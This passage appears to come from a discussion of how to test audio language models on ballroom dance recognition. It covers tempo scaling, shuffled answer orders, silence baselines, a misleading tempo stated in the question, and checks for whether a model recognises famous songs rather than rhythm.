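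Testing an audio language model takes more preparation. Suppose a tester commissions 20 new recordings of each of Ballroom's seven dances, so that no model can have trained on them. The tester scales each recording by seven fixed factors from 0.85 to 1.15 and asks about each version four times, listing the seven dances in a different order each time. This makes 3,920 questions. The order matters because, on HumMusQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer under all four orders for only 35% of the questions. The tester would also ask the questions with silence in place of the recordings to find out which dance the model favours without music.

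If the model relies on tempo, its mistakes should match the competition speeds, so it should label cha chas at 129 BPM as tangos. Errors spread over all the other dances would point to damaged sound or general confusion. Music Flamingo may be sensitive to tempo because it marks each piece of sound with its time in seconds. A beat lasts 12.5 of its 40-millisecond steps at 120 BPM and 11.6 at 129, so the model has to learn that both can belong to the same rhythm.

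A language model could also use tempo to identify dances without having learned to do so from recordings, since its training text probably included the competition rules. It might estimate 129 BPM and infer "tango" from those rules. To check this, the tester can leave a 124 BPM cha cha unaltered and falsely state in the question that its tempo is 129 BPM. If the answer changes to "tango", the model is giving the text more weight than the audio.

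If a model's answers stay the same when the tester speeds up or slows down well-known recordings, the result needs a further check. Keeping the label "cha cha" at every speed would have been good evidence that DeSPerF recognised the rhythm. A large pretrained model may keep the label because it still recognises the song, as the fingerprinting results suggest it could. The tester can compare famous tracks with newly recorded ones by unknown bands at the same tempos. If only the famous tracks keep their labels, the model is probably recognising the songs.
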